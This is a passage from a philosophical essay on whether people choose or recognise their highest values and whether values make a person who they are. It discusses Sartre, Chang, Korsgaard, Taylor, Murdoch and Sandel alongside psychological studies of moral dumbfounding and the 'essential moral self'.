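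But Sartre has to give up a good deal to say this. If the student's mother has a claim on him before he chooses, he is not deceiving himself when he says that the claim imposes itself on him, and Sartre could no longer call this bad faith. Sartre would also have to limit his remark about value existing "only because it is chosen" to the question of which claim should win. The student still has a choice that nobody can make for him, and it may decide the course of his life, but it does not create the values he is choosing between.

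### Chang on commitment

The American philosopher Ruth Chang gives the will a larger role than this. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and other papers, she distinguishes given reasons, which a person has whether or not she wills them, from reasons she creates by an act of will. Sometimes all the given reasons together don't settle what someone should do. Chang thinks this often happens when two options are "on a par", which she distinguishes from being equally good. The person can then commit herself to one of them by putting her will behind it, which gives her a new reason to pursue it. This reason can make it the option she has most reason to choose.

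Suppose a woman is offered a post as a cellist and a place at medical school, and after months of thought she finds that neither is better for her. She might take the post because that offer came first, which Chang calls drifting in *Hard Choices* (2017). Or she might commit herself to music. On Chang's view, this commitment does more than settle the conflict. It creates a new reason for her to practise and to turn down medicine, a reason that another woman with the same talents and offers might not have.

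Chang avoids Taylor's objection because she does not claim that the will creates every reason. The cellist's commitment matters only when her given reasons do not settle the choice, and it cannot justify anything those reasons already rule out. Chang therefore accepts Taylor's point that some values do not depend on choice. The critics, in turn, should accept that someone choosing between worthwhile lives may be doing more than noticing which one she already has stronger reason to choose.

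It is less clear how firmly a commitment can hold someone who is tempted to give it up. If the cellist created her reason by an act of will, she can presumably withdraw it by another, and she would then be without it when she most needs it. MacIntyre raised the same difficulty about fasting, but it matters less here because music and medicine would still be as worthwhile as before if she withdrew her commitment. Someone who had created all his values by choice would have none left if he withdrew that choice.

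### Korsgaard on reflective endorsement

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard goes further than Chang. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that all obligation gets its authority from the person who is under it. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and they then need a reason before they can go on. She says they find one by asking whether they can endorse acting on such a desire, given who they take themselves to be. She calls this self-conception a practical identity, the description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. An auditor tempted to overlook a friend's false invoice may find that she could not do it and still think of herself as an honest auditor. In Korsgaard's view, that identity has authority over her because she endorses it.

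The auditor has something to reason from, so this is not radical choice. People do not choose many of the identities Korsgaard has in mind, such as being someone's daughter or a citizen of a particular country. But a person can stop valuing such an identity, and its duties may then no longer bind her. Taylor's objection to Sartre seems to apply to this freedom. The British political philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar objection in a commentary in the same book. He argued that someone who makes a law for himself can also repeal it, and that on Korsgaard's account, a Mafioso who endorses his gang's code of honour would have a duty to carry out its killings.

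Korsgaard replied that someone who changed her will with every new impulse would have no will, and would only be a place where impulses occurred. So a person who means to act on a principle cannot drop it merely because she feels like it. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's code in a sense obliges him, but she thought that if he reflected further he would find a deeper obligation to give up the role. She argued that everybody needs some practical identity to have reasons to act, and that this need comes from being human, not from being an auditor or a gangster. She concluded that anyone who values a particular identity must value his own humanity and, to be consistent, other people's.

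Many philosophers doubt that last step. A Mafioso might value his own humanity and care nothing for the grocer's. But if the argument works, nobody who acts at all can choose whether to value humanity. Korsgaard therefore agrees with Taylor that people reason from at least one value they did not choose, and that they can judge their other commitments by it. But she thinks this value comes from what a person has to accept in order to act, whereas Taylor thinks some goods would be worth honouring even if people failed to see their worth.

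The argument against radical choice does not decide between the two views, because both deny that anyone chooses his highest values from nothing. Taylor also wanted to overcome subjectivism. Meijer quotes his warning in *Sources of the Self* that moral thinking, which ought to attempt this, can easily become "a celebration of our creative powers". To overcome subjectivism, Taylor needs to show that people discover some goods to be higher, and that they can do so before they have reasons to give.

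## How highest goods are recognised before reasons are given

The critics' first claim is that people recognise the highest goods pre-rationally, in two senses. First, recognition comes before argument in a person's life, as when a child hates cheating long before she can say what is wrong with it. Second, moral argument depends on recognition. An adult may have good reasons for not cheating, but they eventually rest on something like the unfairness to the other players, and if she saw nothing bad in unfairness she would have nothing to reason from.

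Recognising a good before having reasons for it is not in itself irrational, because this pre-rational judgment may agree with every reason the person later finds. It would be irrational only if she held it against reasons she accepts. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman imagines someone who turns a corner and sees a gang of youths set fire to a cat. He sees that this is wrong without inferring it from a principle about animals, and if a friend demanded a reason, he might just point at the cat. Harman doubted that the onlooker had detected anything except the effects of his own upbringing, so the example shows how recognition feels but does not settle whether the onlooker has recognised anything.

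### Plato and Aristotle on upbringing

Plato described people recognising what is good before they can give reasons in the third book of the *Republic* (401–402), where Socrates explains why the future guardians of his city should grow up among good music, poetry and buildings. Socrates says that rhythm and harmony sink into a child early, and that a child used to well-made things notices when something is missing or badly done. The child takes pleasure in what is fine and hates what is shameful while he is still too young to understand why. When he later learns the reason, he welcomes it as something he already knows.

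Aristotle similarly says near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1095b) that students of ethics need a good upbringing, because they must already see that certain acts are noble or shameful ("the that") before they learn why ("the because"). In *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980), the classicist Myles Burnyeat explained how a student might come to see this by doing noble acts under guidance until he enjoys them for what they are. C. S. Lewis drew on Plato and Aristotle in *The Abolition of Man* to defend the training of children's feelings.

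Suppose a boy helps at his uncle's market stall, and the uncle runs after a customer to return an overpayment. After seeing this a few times, the boy feels uneasy whenever the change is wrong. If he later hears a lecture on honesty, he can ask why honesty matters even when nobody would find out. A boy who had learned to treat an overpayment as luck would probably understand the same lecture as advice about keeping customers.

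But a bad upbringing works in the same way. A child who grew up among cruel people might come to enjoy cruelty and welcome arguments for it. An upbringing can also mislead without being obviously bad. Aristotle himself thought that some people were slaves by nature. Early training can give people the starting points they need for moral thought, but they must also be able to discover that some of these are wrong.

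### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Murdoch described a discovery of this kind in *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), later the first essay in *The Sovereignty of Good*. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert, sometimes rude and always tiresomely young. M dislikes D's accent and clothes. But M is a very correct person and behaves beautifully to D throughout, so nobody could tell what she thinks.

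M could have settled into a grievance as time passed, but she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and that she should look again. She thinks carefully about D and tries to be fair. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified. Murdoch adds that the couple may have emigrated, or that D may be dead, to ensure that the change is in M's mind and not in how she acts.

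Murdoch was arguing against philosophers who thought moral life consists of choices and the acts that follow from them. On their view nothing has happened in this story, yet M seems to have done something difficult and good. She decided to look at D, not to like her, and what she then saw was not up to her. Murdoch called this effort attention, a term she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who meant by it a just and loving way of looking at another person.

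This is why Murdoch wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can *see*". If M's son had asked whether D could stay for a month, the earlier M would have seen a choice between a tedious duty and a polite excuse. The later M might have seen a chance to make up for her coldness. In neither case would M have been choosing her values, or felt that she was.

A sceptic will reply that M has only changed how she feels. Murdoch expected some readers to say that M was deceiving herself, perhaps because she could not bear to think her son had made a mistake, so she stipulated that M was moved by love or justice. Real people cannot settle the matter by stipulation. M does have some evidence, because jealousy and snobbery distort people's views of a daughter-in-law whatever she is like, and M has tried to correct for both. But this does not settle which view is right, since the same laugh can be described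 as "spontaneous" or "undignified". M's second view is more credible if it also accounts for things she had to overlook before, such as D's patience with a difficult neighbour. This is piecemeal revision, because M relies on standards of fairness she already had, and she can do it before she can say why simplicity is worth admiring.

### Judging without being able to say why

To test whether people judge before they have reasons, psychologists have given them stories in which the usual reasons do not apply. In the best-known study, *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, siblings Julie and Mark have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of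 flesh from a cadaver that was due for disposal. The interviewer challenged every reason a student gave for a judgment. For comparison, the students also discussed whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, a case with plenty of reasons on both sides.

According to Jonathan Haidt's later book *The Righteous Mind*, only 20 per cent of the students thought what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and 13 per cent thought eating the flesh was. Many condemned the siblings because of inbreeding, remembered that they had used contraception, tried another reason, gave that up too, and still said it was wrong. The researchers defined moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

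For years, much theory relied on this study of 30 students. The teaching notes *Moral Dumbfounding* call it the most cited evidence for the effect and say it is unpublished, though Lund University lists it as a 29-page report. A 2018 doctoral thesis from Limerick, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, says direct evidence for the effect was limited to this study.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, questioned whether the students had lacked reasons. A person may not believe the claim that the siblings came to no harm, or may think that incest breaks a moral rule whether or not it does harm. Royzman and his colleagues asked 53 people about both possibilities. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and endorsed no such rule. Three of these 14 still disapproved, but only one, or 1.9 per cent of the whole group, did so in the stubborn and puzzled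 way that the definition requires.

In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, McHugh and colleagues (2017) measured how often people hold to a moral judgement without being able to give a reason for it. When challenged about four scenarios in interviews, participants admitted to having no reason 17 per cent of the time and fell back on a bare declaration, such as "it's just wrong", another 9 per cent of the time. In two computer tasks, participants could choose an answer saying that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. About 20 per cent of the students and 16 per cent of an online sample chose it. Including bare declarations in the written answers raised these figures to 32 and 24 per cent.

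The results differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Royzman and his colleagues ruled out anyone who agreed with a reason when the interviewer suggested it. But agreeing with a reason is easier than producing one, and someone who agrees may only be grateful for the help. Or she may recognise the reason as familiar, as Plato's child does. One way to tell would be to see whether she applies it elsewhere. If she says that incest is wrong because it damages trust within families, she ought to be uneasy about other things that damage that trust.

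People may have a reason they cannot state. A native speaker hears at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but usually cannot state the rule. Disapproval of incest may also reflect a sound general sense of what families are for, even though the story of Julie and Mark was written to exclude the usual harms. The comparison has a limit, because a community makes its grammar correct by speaking that way, but the critics do not think it can make cruelty good by practising it.

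So the studies lend some support to the idea that people judge before they have reasons, but they do not bear on whether those judgements recognise what is good, since expertise and prejudice can both produce a quick, confident verdict that a person cannot explain. Lacewing, a philosopher writing on moral intuition, asks how quick reactions might develop into expertise. He compares Haidt's emphasis on what is innate with the psychologist Darcia Narvaez's emphasis on how personality develops, and concludes that intuition and reason can be closely connected if reason includes more than explicit argument. Aristotle would have agreed, but an expert needs some way to find out that she has made a mistake.

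### Hypergoods and articulation

Taylor introduced the term "hypergood" in *Sources of the Self* for goods that people use to judge their other goods. Most people strongly value several things, such as honesty, friendship and good work. A hypergood matters incomparably more than these and gives someone "the standpoint from which these must be weighed, judged, decided about" (quoted in Blattberg, 2007, *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*). Scholars disagree about whether Taylor thought everyone has one.

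A woman may hold equal respect for all people as her highest good and also love her family's traditions. At dinner her father and brothers sit and talk while her mother and sisters serve, and she has always thought this a graceful custom. Once she judges it by the standard of equal respect, its grace may begin to look like a way of hiding an injustice. Taylor described this as taking an earlier ideal and "branding it a temptation". He thought believers in equal respect had done this to many of the virtues of traditional family life, much as Jews and Christians had done it to the pagan cults and Plato had done it to the citizen's love of honour.

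The woman may feel all this at the table for years before she can say what troubles her. Taylor called putting such a sense into words "articulation". In *What is Human Agency?* he stressed that articulation can change what it describes. If she first thinks "I am tired of washing up" and later "my mother has never finished a conversation in this room", the second description may turn her irritation into indignation. But it is still a description and can be false, since her mother may dislike those conversations and be glad to get away.

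Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, a thesis on Taylor's ethics, complains that Taylor never explained articulation well enough, given how much he used it. Scripter also quotes the New Zealand philosopher Annette Baier, who observed that what conscience tells us "need not come in verbal form". Baier thought philosophy teachers make students feel muddled when they can't fit their moral reactions under a universal rule, and that the muddle might be the teachers' own. Her point supports Taylor's view that people can know more than they can say. But Taylor thought it matters whether they try. He criticised modern moral theories for covering what people should do while leaving out the goods that make it worth doing, and a good that nobody has put into words is hard to defend or question.

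### Reasoning in transitions

Articulation gives people something to argue about, but it does not show who is right. Taylor observes in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that students who discuss moral disagreement soon ask for criteria. By a criterion they mean a consideration that both sides must accept and that is enough to show which view is correct. A deep moral dispute may have no such consideration, and many people conclude that reason cannot settle it.

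Taylor thought this conclusion came from a mistaken model of argument. Following MacIntyre, he proposed that people can often compare two views by examining the move from one to the other. He began with the physics of Aristotle's followers, who held that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, and who could not explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the barrel. Galileo and his successors treated continued motion as needing no explanation, and could also explain why the earlier physicists had got stuck. A physicist who moved from Aristotle's view to Galileo's would therefore understand more, including about his old difficulties, but he could not describe moving back as a similar gain.

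Taylor thought that people in everyday life most often justify a change of view by showing that it removes an error. His example is a boy called Pete, who screamed at his parents and was arrogant with his younger siblings. He was always unhappy and resentful. His parents told a social worker that he seemed to feel cheated of his rights.

Pete at first believes that his family treats him unfairly, and later that it owes him no more than it owes the other children and that he has behaved badly. Proving to him that all the children get the same would be useless, because he feels that the same is not enough. So the social worker has to find out what he thinks he is missing. She suggests that he believes, without ever having said so, that the eldest child deserves more. Pete recognises the thought but realises he would never have agreed to it as a principle. Once he has put it into words he cannot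 go on believing it, and without it he has no grounds for his resentment.

Pete trusts the second view because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion, so he does not need a neutral standard to compare it with the first. He could return to the first only by losing sight of what he has noticed. Taylor compared this to walking into a classroom, seeming to see a pink elephant, and rubbing one's eyes before looking again. An elephant is no more likely after the second look than before, but people rightly trust the second look because they know what rubbing their eyes does.

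The argument works only if Pete really was confused. Suppose his parents had been giving the younger children presents and giving him chores. The social worker would then have talked him out of a fair complaint, and he might feel just as relieved and sure that he had grown up. A convert to a cult may also say that his old doubts were a confusion. So the argument still needs evidence that the supposed error was an error, which in Pete's case includes how his parents treated all their children. But it can do without a moral premise that both the old Pete and the new one accept and that settles the question by itself.

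Taylor thought that whole societies could make such moves. He mentions the gruesome public execution that opens Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*. The people who watched such executions thought that pain mattered, but they also thought that a terrible crime had upset the order of the cosmos and that a terrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in that order, they lost their reason for letting it outweigh the pain, and the cruelty came to seem pointless. Taylor added that this was only one cause of the change.

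Equal respect for women gained ground in a similar way. Taylor suggested that almost every culture regards human beings as especially important, and that once people can imagine respecting each person regardless of rank or sex, the idea seems right unless there is some reason to reject it. Opponents of women's equality then had to give such a reason. Some said women were less capable, and women refuted this by doing the things they supposedly could not do. Taylor did not claim that argument alone had changed women's position, but he thought it had put their opponents on the defensive.

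This kind of argument may also work on Flanagan's snob, who ranks people by birth and breeding, as M partly did. Someone might show him that he respects breeding because he thinks it makes people considerate, and then point out well-bred people who are inconsiderate. If he replies that he admires breeding whatever its effects, the argument has failed and one would need a different one.

Taylor accepted that a transition shows only that the later view is better than the earlier one, and that a third view may be better still. He also doubted that people can always argue across cultures. He thought that modern people hardly understand what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, and that reason may be unable to settle some disputes.

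### When hypergoods conflict

Hypergoods can conflict, and Taylor never claimed otherwise. A monk who gives up marriage for God and a reformer who finds the highest human life in work and family would each probably think the other has missed something essential. If both claim to recognise what is highest, at least one seems to be mistaken, and a sceptic may suspect that both are.

Two goods can both be real even if nobody can fully meet the demands of both, as Sartre's student found. But hypergoods often do more than compete, because accepting one may mean condemning what followers of another honour. Blattberg quotes Taylor's hope that greater clarity could bring a reconciliation in which our highest aspirations do not "exact a price of self-mutilation", and his admission that explaining how to achieve it was "well beyond my powers". Blattberg adds that the French philosopher Paul Ricœur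 does not share this hope and treats the variety of hypergoods as the tragic side of modern life. Taylor has given reasons to look for a reconciliation in each case, but so far no general reason to expect one.

### Blattberg on creation

Blattberg thinks reason could not reconcile such conflicts even in principle, because people create hypergoods rather than reach them through interpretation. An interpreter has to be faithful to what she interprets, whereas an artist receives an inspiration she often cannot explain, and making room for it may mean damaging things that she and others value. Blattberg sees this violence when new hypergoods replace old ones. Christians who thought their faith had replaced Judaism, for example, often concluded that Judaism had no further reason to exist. He also notes Taylor's own remark that people do not acquire hypergoods just by growing up in certain practices,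 as they do ordinary goods. He therefore regards hypergoods as works of art, and is not surprised that Taylor has failed to argue utilitarians out of theirs.

Blattberg is probably right that no one could have deduced equal respect or Christian charity from earlier practices. But who first thought of an idea does not settle whether it is true or good. A composer may invent a melody, and others may then hear that it is beautiful. Someone who meets the idea of equal respect today has not invented it, and she may find that it explains an unease she has felt since childhood. Blattberg himself says that artists never create from nothing, and that once people have interpreted a creation, it may help bring their goods together.

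Blattberg also challenges Taylor on the Nazis. Taylor had argued that even they did not openly reject the ban on killing human beings, but made excuses, claiming that their victims were not really human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. He concluded that reason could show that the Nazis were wrong, using premises they shared with everyone else, though he did not expect them to listen. Blattberg replies with a 1941 passage in which Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, says that the Nazis never denied that Jews were human.

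The passage counts against the first excuse on Taylor's list, but not against the other two. Goebbels goes on to compare Jews with murderers and child rapists, and says they endanger the unity of the nation. He evidently felt he needed excuses, and the ones he gave are false claims that evidence can refute, although refuting them would not have stopped him.

### Levy on people who will not listen

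In *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (Levy, 2000), Levy questions what it would mean to show that such a person is wrong. He distinguishes two arguments in Taylor. One appeals to the human condition, and Levy thinks it may work in the case Taylor chose but does not generalise. The other appeals to transitions, and Levy holds that everything it establishes is compatible with relativism, the view that moral claims are correct only relative to some outlook. He adds that even a successful argument of either kind would not show that it is irrational to keep rejecting the practice it vindicates.

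Suppose Pete lives in a society where the eldest son inherits everything. When the social worker tells him he seems to think the eldest deserves more, he answers that of course he does, and that his parents have forgotten it. Putting his belief into words strengthens it. A relativist could say that Pete gave up his belief in the original version of the example only because he had grown up among people who value equality.

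Blattberg offers Taylor the reply that people who utterly refuse to join in a shared conversation are by definition less rational. That reply is too easy, because it can be sensible to stop listening to a clever recruiter, and the second Pete has not refused to talk anyway. A better reply draws on Taylor's distinction between how hard it is to change someone's view and whether the change would be a gain. The second Pete presumably has some idea of why eldest sons deserve more, perhaps that they will have to look after everybody else. The social worker can ask whether they do, and whether a younger sister who did it instead would deserve the same.

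Levy is right that nothing guarantees success, and that someone who rejects the better view need not be irrational, since he may be reasoning well from a mistake. Taylor can accept this, because he needs only the possibility that people are wrong about the good, and they can be wrong without being irrational. A list of arguments that have failed to persuade is not enough to establish relativism. Gracia Calandín, in *Charles Taylor*, even uses transitional arguments to criticise moral relativism. Taylor thought that the dispute could not be settled in advance, and that people would have to work through each case to find out.

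### Explaining recognition away

Harman's doubt about the burning cat would remain even if all these arguments succeeded. When a physicist sees a vapour trail and says "there goes a proton", the proton helps to explain why she said it. Harman argued that to explain why the onlooker thinks burning the cat is wrong, we need to mention only the fire, the cat and the onlooker's psychology, including what his parents taught him. The wrongness itself seems to add nothing to the explanation. A sceptic can say the same about M's sense of justice and Pete's dislike of special privileges.

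The cause of a belief does not always discredit it. A girl may believe that seven eights are fifty-six because her teacher made her repeat it. People usually become suspicious when the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. M's jealousy, for example, would have made any daughter-in-law look unpolished. The American philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon gave Harman a related answer in *Moral Explanations* (1985). If the youths had been doing nothing wrong, for instance wrapping the cat in a blanket to put out a fire, the onlooker would not have thought that they were doing wrong. His reaction is at least sensitive to differences that matter morally.

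The sceptic can reply that Sturgeon has assumed which differences matter. Someone who grew up admiring cruelty would also react differently to the two scenes, and would think better of the youths with the matches. We have to rely on our own view of cruelty to say that he is wrong. This is a fair point, but it doesn't apply only to morality, since people also rely on eyesight to check whether their eyes are good.

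Taylor answered the sceptic by asking what should count as the best explanation of human life. People cannot describe what they and others do, or decide what to do next, without words such as "cruel" and "generous". He saw no reason for them to reject their clearest understanding of themselves in favour of a picture of the universe drawn from physics. The argument covers only the ends that people must acknowledge to understand themselves clearly, and not every end they are unable to give up. An incurable smoker, for example, has no duty to smoke.

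This argument gives people a strong reason to keep trusting their considered sense of what is higher while they correct it piece by piece. Taylor also believed that these goods would be worth honouring whatever human beings were like, but he has shown at most that a person could not give up all of them and still make sense of himself.

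## Whether a person is made of their values

People might be unable to choose anything without their values and still exist apart from them, as the detached chooser does. Values would then be like a carpenter's tools, which he needs to build a table but can put down and still be himself. Taylor and Sandel, by contrast, hold that some values are constitutive, meaning that they make a person who he is. Most people know someone who "wouldn't be herself" if she stopped caring about the truth, but it is harder to say what would be gone if she did stop.

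### Knowing where one stands

In *Sources of the Self*, Taylor (1989) began with the question "Who am I?", which a name and a family tree often fail to answer. Someone who replies that he is a Catholic, an anarchist or a Québécois may mean not only that he is strongly attached to this commitment, but also that he relies on it to tell what is worth doing and would be lost without it. "To know who I am," Taylor wrote, "is a species of knowing where I stand."

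1. To know who one is, one has to know where one stands on what matters.
2. Nobody can stand anywhere without distinctions of worth, which together form a framework.
3. Someone who had no such distinctions would be in a crisis, and would not be free.
4. Some framework is therefore a condition of being an intact person.

Taylor compared this with finding one's way in a landscape. A traveller can be lost because she has no map or because she can't find herself on the map she has. Similarly, a nun may doubt whether holiness matters, or she may be sure it does and wonder how far she is from it. Someone who had never thought one thing worthier than another could not have either doubt.

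The argument depends most on the claim about crisis. Taylor points out that people in an identity crisis do not feel liberated. They cannot tell which possibilities are important and which are trivial. He mentions psychiatric patients who, when most uncertain about what they value, also have trouble orienting themselves in physical space. So losing one's standards seems very different from surveying the options with a clear head.

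But these people had a framework and lost it, or want one and cannot find it. The simple weigher, who only compares how much he wants things, might never ask who he is, and if he never asks, he cannot be disoriented by lacking an answer. Taylor would say that he is damaged. But if "intact" just means able to say where one stands, an intact person has a framework by definition, and we learn nothing new about the simple weigher from the argument.

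Taylor also held that people have to understand their lives as stories, because knowing where they stand includes knowing how they got there and where they are heading. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson objected that he has no such sense of his own life and that people can live well without one. Strawson evidently has firm views about what is worth doing, so his case doesn't show that people can do without a framework. But if he describes himself accurately, Taylor was wrong to think that people have to see their lives as stories, though many do.

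It is not always clear whether Taylor's argument is about all human beings or only modern ones. *Strong Evaluations*, a study that reads *Sources of the Self* as a work about human nature, finds that he uses ideas of "the human" ambivalently, and asks whether modern notions such as "identity" and "self" would serve better. Taylor regarded the question "Who am I?" as modern. Martin Luther was in agony over whether God would condemn him, but Taylor doubted that anyone in the sixteenth century would have called this an identity crisis, because Luther never questioned the framework in which he feared damnation. Taylor seems to think that all human beings need a framework, but that only modern people have to search for one.

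This is plausible as a claim about typical human beings, and it is enough to show that having no standards is a poor ideal of freedom. But it does not prove that a chooser without a framework is impossible.

### Locke's punctual self

Taylor called the self he was attacking "punctual" because, like a point, it has no extension. It consists only of awareness of itself and a power to treat everything else about itself as an object. He traced this idea to the English philosopher John Locke, who held that a person's identity over time depends on consciousness. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke imagines the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler and bringing with it the consciousness of the prince's past life. He says everyone would see that this is the same person as the prince. Locke also thought that people could retrain their tastes through practice, and should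 learn to enjoy what is good for them. Someone who does this treats his desires as material to work on, and it is easy to imagine him as separate from them.

Locke was mainly asking a different question from Taylor's. He wanted to know when a man facing judgement is the same person who committed the crime, and he called "person" a forensic term, meaning one we use to assign praise and blame. A thief who now hates theft may still remember stealing. Locke could be right to hold him responsible without having said anything about who he is in the sense that interests Taylor.

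Taylor's better reply to people who admire the punctual self was that they have a framework too, because, like the tough-minded utilitarians, they think their way of living is higher than others. He traced their ideal of detachment through thinkers such as Augustine, Descartes and Montaigne, and argued that the modern sense of self grew out of ideas about the human good.

### Sandel on owning one's ends

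In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, Sandel imagined a person who has ends but is not constituted by any of them. Such a person, Sandel argued, would be "wholly without character, without moral depth", because nothing he cared about would go deep enough to make him one sort of person rather than another. He would also have little self-knowledge. He could list his desires and compare their strength, but this would tell him only what he wanted rather than who he was.

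Sandel therefore thought that deliberation includes finding out who one is. Suppose a woman's brother comes out of prison and asks to live with her. If she only owns her ends, she weighs how much she wants to help him against how much she values her quiet evenings. On Sandel's account, she also asks what she is to him. She may discover that being his sister, with the obligations that brings, has been part of who she is all along, although she has not written to him for years. A friend may see this before she does. If her identity were settled before she had any attachments, a friend could tell her little about it.

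A defender of the detached chooser could reply that a person who chose all her ends might still choose them patiently or greedily, and so have a character of some kind. Sandel can answer that if her patience is just another possession, we learn nothing about her from it, and if it is part of who she is, then she has at least one value she did not select from outside. This answer works against a self with no qualities, but less well against Rawls, who thought that a person's sense of justice could not be just one desire among others.

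Treating deliberation as discovery also raises a problem. The sister might discover that she feels bound to her brother because he frightened her as a child, which would be a good reason to refuse him. Finding out how deep an attachment goes does not settle whether to keep it, and liberals such as the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argue that people can question any attachment they find. Sandel himself allowed that people can redraw the boundaries of the self, so he cannot treat their discoveries as final.

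### Bound without a higher good

Frankfurt thought that what people care about can bind them whether or not it is worth caring about. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he discussed the words Luther is said to have spoken to the imperial assembly at Worms in 1521, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther had the physical power to recant, but he could not bring himself to do it. Unlike an unwilling addict, he did not regard what held him as an alien force, because he had no wish to overcome it. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. In a later essay, he described a mother who concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption and decides to do so. When the time comes, she finds that she can't, although she still thinks it would be best.

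The mother learns something about who she is, much as Sandel describes. But her will binds her to her child even when she judges that another course would be better, so she can be bound without recognising a higher good. A miser or a fanatic might be bound just as firmly.

Luther explained his inability differently. He said his conscience was captive to the word of God, and that he would recant if scripture or plain reason convinced him he was wrong. Taylor could say that Frankfurt kept Luther's inability but left out the reason Luther gave for it. That criticism seems fair in Luther's case, but the mother is also bound, and she has no such reason.

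The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point about why people want to go on living. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he described ground projects, the concerns that give someone's life meaning and give them a reason to care about having a future. A person may have several, and might see no point in carrying on if they all failed. Williams thought a moral theory asks too much if it tells people to sacrifice these projects for the general good, because they would be giving up what makes them interested in being in the world at all. A ground project need not be noble, and could be anything from finishing a cathedral to ruining a former business partner.

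A person's deepest attachments can make him who he is even if what he is attached to has no real worth. The claim that values make people who they are therefore does not support Taylor's claim that people recognise real goods, nor does it depend on it. Frankfurt and Williams both deny that people choose from a position outside all their concerns, and neither appeals to a higher good in doing so.

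### The convert

Saul of Tarsus, later known as the apostle Paul, persecuted Christians before he converted to Christianity. He later wrote that he did not deserve to be called an apostle because he had persecuted the church. His remorse makes sense only if he was the same person who had persecuted it. If Saul's old values had made him the individual he was, that individual would have ceased to exist when he converted, and Paul would have had nothing to repent of.

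The main objection to the claim that values constitute a person is that it confuses practical identity, which is what someone stands for, with being the same individual over time. Sandel invites the confusion when he writes as though someone who lost an attachment could become a different person. He and Taylor can reply that they mean only practical identity, but then the claim may amount only to the trivial point that someone whose deepest values change no longer has the same deepest values.

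The claim that a person is made of their values is not trivial if some values affect much more of a person's life than others. A man who loses his taste for anchovies can go on as before. The apostle Paul's conversion changed what his training and friendships meant to him and made him ashamed of acts he had been proud of, so anyone describing him would have to mention it.

The objection also supports the idea of a detached chooser less than it seems to. Paul survived the loss of some of his values, but by his own account he was zealous for God both before and after his conversion, so it never left him without values. Even if someone could lose all his values at once and remain the same individual, he would have no standard left to choose by.

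### Which changes seem to make someone a different person

Psychologists have studied which changes people think would make someone a different person. For *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five online studies with American participants. In one, people read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. In each version of the story, he either comes out unchanged or loses one of his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the patient was still Jim.

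| What participants considered | Participants | Moral traits | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim after the operation (1 = still Jim, 7 = not Jim) | 148 | 4.8 | Memories 3.7, desires 3.7, object recognition 2.7, no change 2.3 |
| A pill that removes one trait (0–100% change) | 209 | 60.7 | Personality 51.8, desires 40.4, memory 39.2, perception 37.7 |
| A soul that moves to a new body (1–7, higher = trait moves with it) | 318 | 4.7 | Memories 4.2, desires 4.1, perception 2.4, bodily traits 2.2 |
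| Which of two traits survives reincarnation (share of trials) | 118 | 59–89% | Personality 6–47% |
| An old friend after 40 years (0–100% change to true self) | 79 | 62.3 | Personality 45.3, basic cognition 38.1, memory 36.1, preferences 31.1, perception 29.7 |

The ranking was consistent, and *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication that also compared morality with ideology and religion. But the ratings were moderate. The midpoint of the scale for Jim was 4, so people who read that he had lost his conscience leaned only slightly towards denying that he was Jim. Those who read that he no longer wanted anything leaned slightly towards saying that he still was. Jim without desires resembles a chooser with no ends, but he is hard to imagine, because in the story he otherwise thinks and acts as before.

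Most of the moral traits in these studies also differed from the commitments Taylor had in mind. People of almost any outlook can be empathetic and honest, whereas a Catholic or an anarchist defines himself by beliefs that many others reject. In the study with the pill, religious piety scored 52 per cent, the lowest of the twelve moral traits and slightly below cherished memories of time spent with one's parents. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) found that memories and widely shared moral beliefs matter more to perceived identity than controversial moral beliefs do. So the results show that people expect someone they know to remain decent, but they do not show that people think his particular framework makes him who he is.

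### Families of people with dementia

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) went on to study people whose relatives really had changed. They used online support groups to recruit 248 friends and relatives of patients with one of three diseases. Of these patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can damage empathy and restraint, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison. About three-quarters of the participants were describing a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day. They rated the patient's symptoms and how far the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and 15 personality traits, such as humour and curiosity. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

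On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), average ratings of whether the patient was still the same person underneath were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar extent, so disability alone does not explain the difference.

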